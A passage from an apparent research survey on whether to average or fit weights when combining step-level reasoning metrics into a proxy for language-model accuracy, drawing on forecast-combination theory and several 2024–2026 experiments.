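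This formula is exact for an average. For the correlation between a metric and accuracy, $r$ becomes the product of the metric's within-family correlation and accuracy's, because similarity within families makes a chance correlation more likely only if it holds for both. If both within-family correlations are 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the 15 models are equivalent to between seven and eight independent ones. With eight independent models, a metric that is pure noise reaches a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy about 18% of the time, and the best of 18 independent noise metrics does so about 97% of the time.

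Families also make overfitting possible with very few weights. If a metric picks up only a style that a developer's models share, such as how they number their steps, all three members of a family get the same score. Four such metrics and a constant can reproduce the average accuracies of five families exactly. With a within-family correlation of 0.7, this fit would account for roughly three quarters of the variation in accuracy, compared with the 4/14 (29%) expected from four ordinary noise metrics. The composite would pass a test on a fourth member of any of those families but fail on a model from a new family.

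None of these correlations is known for the models in *Putnam-AXIOM*, and real families are less regular than five groups of three. Some families are large, others have a single member, and a developer may train its models on the outputs of another developer's models. The numbers are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### When equal weights win

A simple average avoids these problems because its weights aren't fitted to the models' accuracies, but it ignores any real differences in how useful the metrics are. It works better than fitted weights when ignoring those differences causes less error than fitting weights to so few models.

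*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new data. For 18 metrics, that would be 270 to 360 models. In one of the paper's examples, with 90 students and ten predictors, predictions from equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with later grades, compared with 0.57 for cross-validated regression weights. In another, with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, regression weights did better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

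Equal weights can do this well because the choice of weights often matters little. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and uncorrelated, the composites $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.5, the composites have a correlation of 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, and cites Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) for a mathematical treatment of when equal weights perform better. This only holds while the signs of the weights stay the same, since $X + Y$ and $X - Y$ are uncorrelated.

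Economists encountered the same problem when they combined forecasts of growth or inflation. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a simple average often beats sophisticated weights, even though the weights should do better. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it using the case of two forecasts. Their algebra also works for two metrics if each metric is first converted into a prediction of accuracy.

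Give the predictions weights $w$ and $1-w$. Let their errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $c$. The error variance of the composite is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)c$$

Some weight $w^*$ makes this as small as possible. Let $D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c$, which is the variance of the difference between the two predictions. An estimated weight $\hat w$ that is right on average, and independent of the errors it will meet on new models, gives

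$$V(w^*) + \operatorname{var}(\hat w)\,D$$

while equal weights give

$$V(w^*) + \left(w^* - \tfrac12\right)^2 D$$

In the *bias-variance decomposition*, equal weights have a fixed error (the bias), while the error in fitted weights varies with the sample of models (the variance). Fitting is more accurate only if the standard error of the fitted weight is smaller than the distance between the ideal weight and one half.

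For example, suppose the first metric predicts accuracy with an error variance of 100, a typical error of 10 percentage points. The second has an error variance of 150, and the covariance is 50. The ideal weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which bring the variance down to 83.3. The simple average gets 87.5. To price the fitted weights one can use Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, who put the cost of estimation at the ideal variance times $(m-1)/T$, for $m$ forecasts and $T$ observations. Two metrics and 15 models give $83.3/15 = 5.6$, so the fitted weights end up at 88.9 and lose to the average. They would draw level at 20 models. (The formula is the best case for fitting, so the real break-even point is probably a little higher.)

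The typical error is 9.13 percentage points with the ideal weights, 9.35 with equal weights and 9.43 with fitted weights, and these differences are too small to notice. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues quote it as adding that, in one well-known example, the average's advantage had "no practical significance".

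The stakes rise with the number of metrics. Let $R_{\text{best}}$ be the correlation with accuracy that the ideal weights would achieve over all models, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the correlation that the simple average would achieve. Applying the earlier formula for new models to both (the average needs only a constant and one slope to predict accuracy), fitting has the smaller squared error only if

$$\frac{1-R_{\text{best}}^2}{1-R_{\text{avg}}^2} < \frac{n-p-2}{n-3}$$

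With ten metrics and 15 models, the right-hand side is 0.25. If the average has a correlation of 0.60, fitting is worthwhile only if the ideal weights would reach at least 0.92. If they would reach 0.70, fitting becomes worthwhile at 48 models. Dawes's rule requires 150 to 200 models here, which would be right if the ideal weights beat equal ones by only 0.02 or 0.03. His rule is therefore cautious, and it makes most sense where the maximum is flat.

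Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also mentions instability, meaning that the process that generates the data can change and make previously correct weights wrong. This is a concern for language models because developers keep changing how they train them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that in the usual tests of forecast accuracy, estimating the weights adds, to a first approximation, no sampling variability, and that variability in the underlying forecasts can swamp even large differences due to the weights. The first claim relies on an approximation that needs far more than 15 observations. But the second probably carries over, because noise in the metrics could easily hide which of two weightings is better.

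Psychologists also disagree about how often equal weights outperform fitted ones. De Rooij and colleagues describe a 1970s dispute in which Wainer recommended equal weights in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they helped only in very limited ones. In *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, Davis-Stober (2011) showed how to calculate which true weights favour a fixed scheme over least squares, and what proportion of all possible true weights they make up. The calculation uses the sample size, the error variance and how predictable the outcome is.

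Fixed weights don't have to be equal. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *A Constrained Linear Estimator for Multiple Regression*, looked for the fixed weights with the smallest worst-case error when nobody knows how useful each metric is. For standardised metrics, these weights are the leading eigenvector of the metrics' correlation matrix, which gives the composite the largest variance of any weights of the same overall size. When all metrics have the same positive correlation with one another, this is the simple average. The calculation uses no accuracies, so it can't overfit to them. For ROSCOE, it would probably give the most weight to whatever the many embedding-based metrics have in common. That is safe against the worst case, but a poor choice if what they share is the length of the trace.

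### What a simple average needs

Equal weights do well only under certain conditions, which can easily fail for step-level metrics.

The signs of the weights matter most. If two uncorrelated, standardised metrics each have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, their average has a correlation of 0.71. Reversing the sign of one metric reduces that to zero. Dawes and Corrigan fixed every sign in advance and then drew the weights at random, ten thousand times per example. On average, the random weights predicted outcomes about as well as weights derived from expert judgments. This method requires knowing the signs beforehand. Everyone expects a better undergraduate record to go with better results in graduate school, but the ROSCOE metrics often had the wrong sign on the models in *Putnam-AXIOM*.

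Learning only the signs from data is much easier than learning the weights, but 15 models aren't always enough to get the signs right. If a metric's true correlation with accuracy is 0.5, the correlation measured on 15 independent models will have the wrong sign about 3% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.2, this rises to 24%, so about four out of 18 such metrics would be averaged with the wrong sign.

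The metrics also need a common scale. If a useless metric has ten times the standard deviation of one whose correlation with accuracy is 0.7, the average of their raw scores correlates with accuracy at only about 0.07.

Standardising solves this, but the average still gives more and less useful metrics the same weight. If a metric whose correlation with accuracy is 0.6 is averaged with $K-1$ noise metrics, all standardised and uncorrelated with each other, the average's correlation with accuracy is $0.6/\sqrt{K}$. This is 0.42 with one noise metric and 0.14 with 17. Averaging in a second metric improves on using the first alone only if the second's correlation with accuracy is at least 41% as large as the first's, assuming the two are uncorrelated. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the figure rises to 73%, because the second metric adds less new information.

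Redundancy can hurt even when all the metrics are equally accurate. Suppose two metrics have uncorrelated errors, and 16 others are near-copies of each other, with errors that have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each of the first two. Averaging all 18 removes only about 10% of a single metric's error variance, while averaging just the first two removes half. This is a special case of a result by Elliott and Liao, who assume equal error variances, no negative correlations between errors and no negative ideal weights. Where a simple average does worst under those assumptions, the ideal solution is to discard some of the forecasts and average the rest. That suggests a sparse combination that needs no fitted weights, but using 15 accuracies to choose which metrics to discard brings back the selection problem.

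### Between averaging and fitting

*Regularisation* is a compromise that limits how far the data can move the weights. It usually adds a penalty, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, to the least-squares sum. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fitting, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the weights less freedom.

De Rooij and colleagues explain the benefit with a formula that Darlington published in 1978. Take a single metric whose true weight is $\beta$ and whose fitted weight is $b$, and multiply $b$ by some $s$ between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the result is

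$$s^2\operatorname{var}(b) + (1-s)^2\beta^2$$

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The best value of $s$ is always below 1. For a metric whose true correlation with accuracy is $r$, it comes to

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{(1-r^2)/r^2}{n-3}}$$

With 15 models, one should keep 82% of the fitted weight if $r$ is 0.53 but only a third of it if $r$ is 0.2.

This applies to predicting the accuracy itself. If a proxy only has to rank models, shrinking all its weights by the same factor doesn't help, because the ranking and the correlation stay the same. A penalty helps only if it changes the weights relative to each other, and the methods differ in how they do that.

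| Method | Penalty or constraint | What it assumes | Where a heavy penalty leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | $\sum_k w_k^2$ | Many metrics matter a little | Weights proportional to each metric's covariance with accuracy |
| Lasso | $\sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert$ | Only a few metrics matter | The one metric most correlated with accuracy |
| Non-negative weights | $w_k \ge 0$ | The signs are known | (no penalty to increase) |
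| Shrinkage towards equality | $\sum_k (w_k-\bar w)^2$ | The metrics are about equally useful, with aligned signs | The simple average |

The table assumes standardised metrics. Without standardisation, ridge and lasso penalise metrics with small numerical values most heavily, because those metrics need larger weights.

Ridge regression always has a single solution, even with 18 metrics and 15 models, and it spreads the weight over similar metrics. With a heavy penalty, each metric's weight depends almost entirely on its own covariance with accuracy. The weights are much more stable than those from least squares, but their signs still come from the same few models.

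The lasso is the usual way to find a sparse combination because it sets many weights to exactly zero. In the limit of a heavy penalty, it keeps only the best single metric out of 18, and that choice is subject to luck. Among nearly identical metrics, it tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps may change when a single model is removed from the sample.

Requiring non-negative weights can rule out the best combination, because a negative weight isn't always a sign of overfitting. Claeskens and colleagues show that the ideal weight of the worse of two forecasts is negative whenever the correlation between their errors is higher than the ratio of the smaller to the larger standard deviation. If the errors of two metrics have standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 and a correlation of 0.9, the ideal weights are 1.4 and −0.4. Subtracting some of the worse metric cancels part of the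 error that they share. However, this requires precise estimates, and Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by its own accuracy. For ROSCOE, the greater danger is that the assumed signs are wrong. Requiring non-negative weights on the metrics as defined would have removed Informativeness Chain, which had a strong negative correlation with accuracy.

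Shrinking the fitted weights towards equality comes closest to what the theory of equal weights recommends. In the earlier example with two metrics, the ideal weight on the better one was 2/3 and the equal weight was 1/2. Moving 3/7 of the way from 1/2 to the fitted weight gives an error variance of 85.7, lower than with either the simple average (87.5) or the fitted weights (88.9). De Rooij and colleagues show that standard lasso and ridge software can do this if one enters the sum of all the metrics without a penalty, adds each metric's deviation from the model's own average score, and penalises only the weights on the deviations. They found that this predicted better on a psychological questionnaire, even though some of the questionnaire's scales pointed in opposite directions. However, if half the signs are wrong, the method starts from a bad average and needs plenty of data to move away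 from it.

All the penalties require choosing $\lambda$. The 3/7 above came from knowing the ideal weight, which nobody does in practice. The usual solution is *cross-validation*, which means fitting the weights on some of the models, testing them on the rest, repeating with different splits and keeping the $\lambda$ that predicts best. If members of the same family end up in both the fitting and test sets, a composite fitted to house style will still predict well, and the chosen penalty will be too small. Leaving out whole families avoids this, but five families provide only five tests for choosing $\lambda$.

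## Experiments that compare averages with fitted weights

### Fitting ROSCOE metrics to labelled explanations

In 2024, Mohta, de Silva and colleagues at Amazon compared the two approaches directly on ROSCOE metrics in *ReScorer*. They used short explanations of why a product did or didn't match a category description, all written by Claude v1, an early Anthropic model. They wanted one score per explanation, so that a person could check the products whose explanations scored worst. They computed 14 ROSCOE metrics and combined them first with a plain mean and then with logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the metrics, using weights fitted to human labels, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

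Annotators rated 2,962 explanations from 764 tasks and found only 52 poor. Training on so few would be difficult, so Mohta and colleagues made more poor examples by swapping explanations between products. An *easy swap* takes an explanation from a random other example, usually from a different task, so it may discuss shower curtains when the product is an air freshener. A *hard swap* takes one from the same task, so it refers to the right category but the wrong product. They made 2,962 swaps of each kind, then used 80% of all the examples for training and 20% for testing.

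Their measure of success was Somers' D, which Golovneva and colleagues had also used. Take every possible pair of one good and one poor explanation. Then

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs where the good one scores higher} - \text{pairs where the poor one scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A useless score gives about 0, and one that rates the poor explanations higher gives a negative number. The table shows the results on four versions of the test set.

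| Method | Human labels only | With easy swaps | With hard swaps | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss scores | −0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Claude v2 as judge | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Best single ROSCOE metric | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Simple average | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| *Fitted weights, trained on:* | | | | |
| Human labels only | 0.22 | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
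| Human labels and easy swaps | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Human labels and hard swaps | −0.11 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Human labels and both | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On the full mix, the best fitted weights scored 0.62, and the simple average scored 0.02. Excluding ties, the fitted score ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, while the simple average ordered 51% correctly, hardly better than guessing. The fitted score also beat the judge and cost about a ninth as much.

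The 0.62 is roughly the midpoint between 0.96 on easy swaps and 0.29 on hard ones, because the poor explanations in the mix are split about evenly between the two. So most of the success comes from detecting explanations that belong to another task.

It is strange that the simple average failed to detect even the swapped explanations. Part of the reason is that a swapped explanation is a real one written by the same model, so nothing in the text itself shows that it was swapped. Of the 12 metrics that the paper defines, six measure only the explanation (its repetition, grammar, perplexity and contradictions between steps), so on swaps they can add only noise to the average. Mohta and colleagues also don't mention rescaling the metrics. If they didn't, the metrics with the widest spread would have dominated the average.

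Wrong signs may have contributed too. The "best single metric" in the table is Repetition-Step, which compares the steps of an explanation with each other and does not use the product. The fitted weights could reach 0.96 on easy swaps only by including metrics that use the product. If the researchers picked the best metric by its signed D on the full mix, those metrics may well have had the wrong sign, which a negative weight would correct. This is a guess, because the paper gives neither the weights nor each metric's own D. It does give examples of good explanations with bad scores. One that correctly distinguished glue bars from glue guns got a low repetition score because it kept repeating the word "glue". Others got low grammar scores because they quoted ungrammatical product listings.

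### What the human-labelled errors can show

On the explanations that annotators had found poor, the order reverses. The weights that did best on the mixed set got −0.11 and the simple average got 0.21. These numbers are too noisy to show overfitting to artificial errors. This part of the test set had only about 10 poor explanations (a fifth of 52), and with so few, a score that contains no information will fall between −0.36 and 0.36 about 95% of the time. For example, the coin-toss baseline got −0.31, which happens if the coin gives a 1 to eight of ten poor explanations and to half of the good ones.

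Weights trained on human labels alone scored 0.22, the same as the average. This is the fairest comparison in the table for real errors, because the training and test sets contain the same kind of mistake. The regression had about 42 poor explanations to learn 14 weights from, or three per weight, and unsurprisingly fitting did not improve the score.

The results on swaps are more reliable because the test set has about 600 of each kind. On these, the weights clearly depend on the type of error in the training data. Weights fitted to human labels got −0.09 on hard swaps, so they tended slightly to score the explanations about the wrong product higher. This result is nearly three standard errors below zero, so it is probably not due to chance.

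A few features of the experiment also favour the fitted weights. Mohta and colleagues split the data by example rather than by task, so most tasks appear in both the training and test sets, and the same explanation can appear as a genuine example in one set and as a swap in the other. They also seem to have used test results to choose their final training mix, but this hardly matters because the second-best mix scored 0.61.

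Claude v1 wrote every explanation, which is the most important limitation for a proxy that ranks models. The regression had thousands of rows, but all were in one model's style, and Mohta and colleagues didn't test the weights on another model's explanations. The experiment is good evidence that a simple average of ROSCOE metrics can be useless where a weighted sum of the same metrics works, but it provides no evidence about overfitting to models.

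### Averaging language models that grade journal articles

Averages do much better when the scores are all meant to measure the same thing. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, asked language models to grade the quality of 2,780 health and life-science articles from their titles and abstracts. The models and prompt variants together produced 23 scores per article. Each score was an average of five runs, and averaging the runs gave better agreement with the human grades than a single run in all 16 settings tested.

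Thelwall and Mohammadi compared five ways of using the 23 scores: the mean, the median, the average rank, the single best model and a weighted sum. The average rank did about as well as the mean, and the median usually did worse. The weights in the sum couldn't be negative, and an optimiser chose them to maximise the rank correlation with human grades. To guard against overfitting, they used tenfold cross-validation, so each fit used nine tenths of the articles.

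Each article had two human grades. Thelwall gave one himself, although he isn't an expert in these fields. The other was the average grade of the article's department in the UK's national research assessment, which published only departmental results.

| Field | Mean | Best single | Fitted | Mean | Best single | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Thelwall's grades* | | | *Department grades* | | |
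| Clinical medicine | 0.387 | 0.364 | 0.403 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.118 |
| Public health | 0.419 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.291 | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| Allied health | 0.489 | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.380 | 0.410 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 0.515 | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.541 | 0.552 |
| Biology | 0.456 | 0.408 | 0.467 | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.319 |
| Agriculture and veterinary | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.327 | 0.341 | 0.310 |
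| All articles | 0.463 | 0.427 | 0.497 | 0.369 | 0.339 | 0.400 |

When tested against Thelwall's grades, the mean beat the best single model in all six fields. This comparison favours the single model, because the best one can be identified only after seeing the human grades. When tested against the department grades, the mean beat the best single model in only one field, but trailed it by at most 0.016 in the others.

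Fitting the weights gained very little within fields. The fitted sum beat the mean in five fields of six on one set of grades and three of six on the other, with differences between −0.033 and 0.021. On all the articles together it gained about 0.03 on both. This pattern fits Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 observations per predictor. Each field had 450 articles for fitting 23 weights, or about 20 per weight, and the pooled data had over 100. (Some of the pooled gain could also come from differences between fields, if some models happened to track which fields get higher grades.)

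Thelwall and Mohammadi prefer the simple mean because it needs no human grades and because fitted weights gave much lower correlations in some of the ten test folds. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because a fold within one field has only 50 articles, so its correlation would vary by 0.1 or more whatever the weights.

This study combined graders' scores rather than step-level metrics, which makes averaging much easier. All 23 scores estimate the same grade, so a higher number always means "better" and their separate errors partly cancel. Repetition and perplexity metrics, by contrast, measure different things. The cross-validation also held out articles but kept the same 23 graders, so it didn't test what would happen if a grader were replaced.

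### When weights should be specific to one model

Fitting a proxy to a particular model is a fault when the proxy has to compare models, but an advantage when the task is to choose among answers from one model known in advance. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers to the same question and take the most frequent one, which is called *majority voting* or *self-consistency*. Giving some votes more weight than others can often improve accuracy further.

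Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out what those weights should be when a process reward model has scored every answer. Suppose that an answer has score $p$, the model gets this question right with probability $q$, and there are $m$ different candidate answers. If the samples are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely, the best weight for the vote is

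$$w = \log\frac{P(p \mid \text{correct})}{P(p \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term depends on how well the reward model separates this model's right answers from its wrong ones. The second depends on how reliable the model is. Suppose a score of 0.3 is twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones, which makes the first term −0.69. With four candidates, a model that is right 40% of the time has a second term of +0.69, so its vote has zero weight. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the second term is −0.29 and the total is −0.98, so the same score should count against its answer.

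When Kuang and colleagues estimated the best weights from real data, the curves relating score to weight differed a lot between pairs of language model and reward model, and low scores often had negative weights. Ordinary weighted voting uses the raw score as the weight, so it can't count a low score against an answer. If four samples agree on one answer with scores of 0.3 each, and a fifth gives another answer with a score of 0.9, raw scores favour the first answer by 1.2 to 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes the totals to −0.8 and 0.4, and the second answer wins.

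The method that worked best in most cases needs just one fitted number, the score $b$ at which a vote changes from positive to negative:

$$w(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Kuang and colleagues chose $b$ separately for each pair, using 1,000 questions from MATH with known answers, and tested it on the other 6,500 questions with 32 samples per question. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over five language models.

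| Reward model | Majority vote | Raw scores as weights | One fitted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 55.8 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 55.8 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 55.8 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 55.8 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 57.5 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Fitting added two or three points on average with four of these reward models and nothing with the other. The gains varied widely between language models. With the Llama3.1-Mistral reward model, the two DeepSeek models gained 5.4 and 6.3 points, while the larger Qwen model gained 0.7. The gains were also smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where only 100 questions were available for fitting.

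More flexible weights did worse. Kuang and colleagues also tried to estimate the whole theoretical formula, including the full distribution of scores for right and wrong answers. With the Llama3.1-Mistral reward model, this averaged 58.6%, compared with 61.2% for a single fitted number. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of estimating the formula for individual questions, since their estimates of $q$ were typically off by more than 0.2. So even where model-specific weights are the right idea, fitting very few of them can work better.

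Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, used a method closer to a composite of step-level metrics. They trained a ranker built from decision trees to choose among a model's answers using five features:

- the length of the answer
- how often the model gave it, relative to the most frequent answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
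- how far the least typical step of a trace strays from the rest of that trace
- how many intermediate points the traces leading to this answer have in common

With 99 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B, the ranker's accuracy was higher than majority voting's by 6.8% on PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things), 8.0% on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 3.6% on MATH500. These are relative gains. Accuracy on MATH500 was about 60%, so the gain there was roughly two percentage points.

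The features helped most in combination. On MATH500, removing either answer frequency or shared intermediate points alone made little difference, but removing both lowered accuracy by 5.7%. A simple average couldn't have used them as the ranker did. On HotpotQA, for instance, the ranker penalised a frequent answer if the traces leading to it had little in common, presumably because such agreement may be a coincidence.

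Answer length was among the most useful features on the two question-answering datasets. Marina and colleagues explain that correct answers tend to be short and clean, while wrong ones more often include bits of explanation or broken formatting. Length is therefore a good clue for choosing between two answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but it could be very misleading when comparing Llama with another model, since a model that habitually answers in full sentences would lose points for its style.

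When Marina and colleagues repeated the experiment with Olmo-3-7B, the ranker consistently beat the alternatives on HotpotQA and MATH500 but not on PopQA. They think this is because too few training questions had both right and wrong answers among Olmo's samples, which suggests that they trained a new ranker for Olmo. Neither they nor Kuang and colleagues report applying weights fitted on one model to another. Rankers trained on PopQA or HotpotQA did much worse on MATH500 than one trained on mathematics, so even a change of questions was risky.

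### Weights chosen by judgement

For several composites from 2026, researchers chose the weights themselves instead of fitting them. They then usually checked whether other reasonable weights would give a similar result.

Pathak and colleagues tested the equal weights in their score by dropping one of its four qualities (faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality) at a time and measuring how well a model's average score on five benchmarks predicted its score on a sixth. The rank correlation was 0.71 with all four qualities. It fell to 0.62 without coherence and to 0.63 without utility, stayed the same without faithfulness, and rose to 0.75 without factuality. Dropping factuality also made the score better at separating models of similar accuracy.

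On those numbers alone, one would drop factuality. Pathak and colleagues kept it because it was the only quality that carried much independent information, and because they wanted to catch reasoning that is coherent but rests on an invented fact. Such errors are rare in their benchmarks, which are mostly arithmetic. Keeping it seems to me the right design choice, because weights fitted to those benchmarks would discard a metric that is mainly useful elsewhere. But the equal weights therefore rest on an argument about what matters, and the data provide mild evidence against them.

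In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) combine six scores: correctness, consistency over repeated runs, robustness to rewording, coherence between neighbouring steps, efficiency and stability of the trace. They score seven models using seven sets of weights, each designed for a different use, such as medical triage or legal work. Six of the sets rank the models identically. The seventh, for small devices, puts half the weight on efficiency, and two pairs of models with almost equal scores swap places.

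Şenol and colleagues attribute this stability to correlations between the scores. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency all depend on the same extracted answers and correlate with one another at 0.57 to 0.93, so moving weight among them changes little. Coherence is the exception, correlating with correctness at −0.08. The legal weights, which give coherence the largest share, should therefore produce a different ranking.

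A score's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much the models differ on it.

| Score | Legal weight | Gap between best and worst model | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.15 | 0.357 | 0.054 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.073 |
| Robustness | 0.20 | 0.318 | 0.064 |
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.101 | 0.035 |
| Efficiency | 0.03 | 0.315 | 0.009 |
| Stability | 0.02 | 0.107 | 0.002 |

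Coherence has the largest weight but less influence than correctness, consistency or robustness, because the models' coherence scores are so close together. Standardising the six scores before applying the same legal weights moves DeepSeek-V3 from second place to fifth and LLaMA-3.1-70B from fourth to second. Standardising isn't necessarily better, since it may exaggerate differences too small to matter. But the ranking is stable only for one choice of scale, and the seven sets of weights don't test that choice.

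Errors in the scoring program had affected the rankings more than the choice of weights did. An earlier version could mark a multiple-choice answer as correct because the letter "D" appeared in a word like "drastic", and it treated two phrasings of the same answer as inconsistent. With those scores, different sets of weights produced substantially different rankings. These differences mostly disappeared after Şenol and colleagues fixed the program.

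In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic check on a composite score for AI agents that use financial data tools. The score is the plain mean of nine metrics covering tool choice, efficiency, the reasoning process and the final answer. They recomputed the ranking of 13 models after leaving out each metric in turn, after weighting the four groups of metrics equally, and after replacing the mean with the median. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, never fell below 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order in any recomputed ranking.

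A ranking this stable shows that the choice of weights hardly matters, but not that the metrics measure good reasoning. If all nine metrics rose with the length of the trace, every set of weights would rank the models by length, and the ranking would be just as stable.

A metric can be misleading without changing the ranking, as the weakest model in *FinTrace* shows. Qwen-3.5-9B got perfect marks on both efficiency metrics because it made hardly any tool calls, and it was the worst of the 13 models on almost everything else. Those two metrics supply more than half of its overall score of 0.412, but it still comes last because the other models score much higher on the remaining seven. Similarly, in Şenol and colleagues' scores, Phi-2 has the lowest correctness of the seven models and the highest coherence. Their coherence metric checks only for contradictions between neighbouring sentences,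 so a one-sentence answer automatically gets full marks. Metrics like these could decide the ranking of models that are closer in ability.

Cao and colleagues collected separate evidence for their scores from human annotators. Six annotators, who didn't know which model they were grading, scored 90 trajectories on three of the nine metrics. Their scores ranked the models in the expected order and largely agreed with the automatic judge's. But the trajectories came from only three models, and the composite already includes two metrics of the final answer, so some agreement with correctness is built in.

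## Tests on benchmarks and model families left out of the fitting

Mohta, Thelwall and Kuang and their colleagues all tested fitted weights on new texts, but never on a new model. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did include new models in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, and their fitted weights worked well. This is the strongest evidence so far that fitting can produce a useful composite. However, their metrics differ in kind from ROSCOE's. Like TFA, they measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, without using the model's own trace.

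### Eighty metrics from one text

The model reads a problem followed by an expert solution. Before each token of the solution, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the expert's next token is 120, as in the gum problem, and the model gives 120 a probability of 0.3 and its favourite, 110, a probability of 0.5. Patel and colleagues compute ten statistics at every such position:

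- the cross-entropy, which is −log 0.3, or about 1.2
- whether the expert's token is among the model's top 1, 2, 3 or 5 guesses (four statistics, here no, yes, yes and yes)
- the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability
- the rank of the expert's token (2) and the reciprocal of that rank (0.5)
- the margin between the top guess and the expert's token (0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2)
- the probability of the top guess if that guess is wrong (0.5), and zero otherwise

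They average each statistic over the solution in eight ways. One way counts all tokens equally. Others give more weight to rare tokens, for example, or to positions where the model is uncertain. If $m_t$ is the statistic at position $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight there, the metric is

$$\Phi = s\,\frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1, set in advance so that a higher score should be better. Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 metrics. TFA is one of them (top-1 agreement with equal weights).

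The "experts" were three large open-weight models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Patel and colleagues kept solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution because this worked better than the whole text. Computing the metrics takes less than five minutes per evaluation, while running a model once on 100 problems takes about two hours.

The tests covered 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six benchmarks: AIME 2025 and HMMT (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), USACO (competitive programming), and parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (academic and professional knowledge). Spearman's ρ, the correlation between two rankings, measured agreement with accuracy.

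The simplest proxy was the *single metric* with the highest average ρ on the benchmarks used for fitting. For the *three-metric combination*, Patel and colleagues tried all 82,160 ways of choosing three metrics from 80, each with a range of positive and negative weights, and kept the best.

The third proxy, a *ranking support vector machine*, uses all 80 metrics and learns from pairs. Take two models on the same benchmark, where A was more accurate than B. The composite should score A higher than B by at least 1, and any shortfall adds a penalty. In its standard form, the method chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

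$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{\text{pairs}} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - w\cdot(\Phi_A - \Phi_B)\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero if A leads by 1.4, 0.7 if A leads by 0.3, and 1.5 if A trails by 0.5. The first term keeps the weights small, as in ridge regression, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method compares models only within a benchmark, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't matter.

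The table shows the rank correlations on benchmarks left out of the fitting. The first row is a common baseline, the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text.

| Proxy | Mean | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | USACO | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on web text | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Single metric | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
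| Three metrics | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
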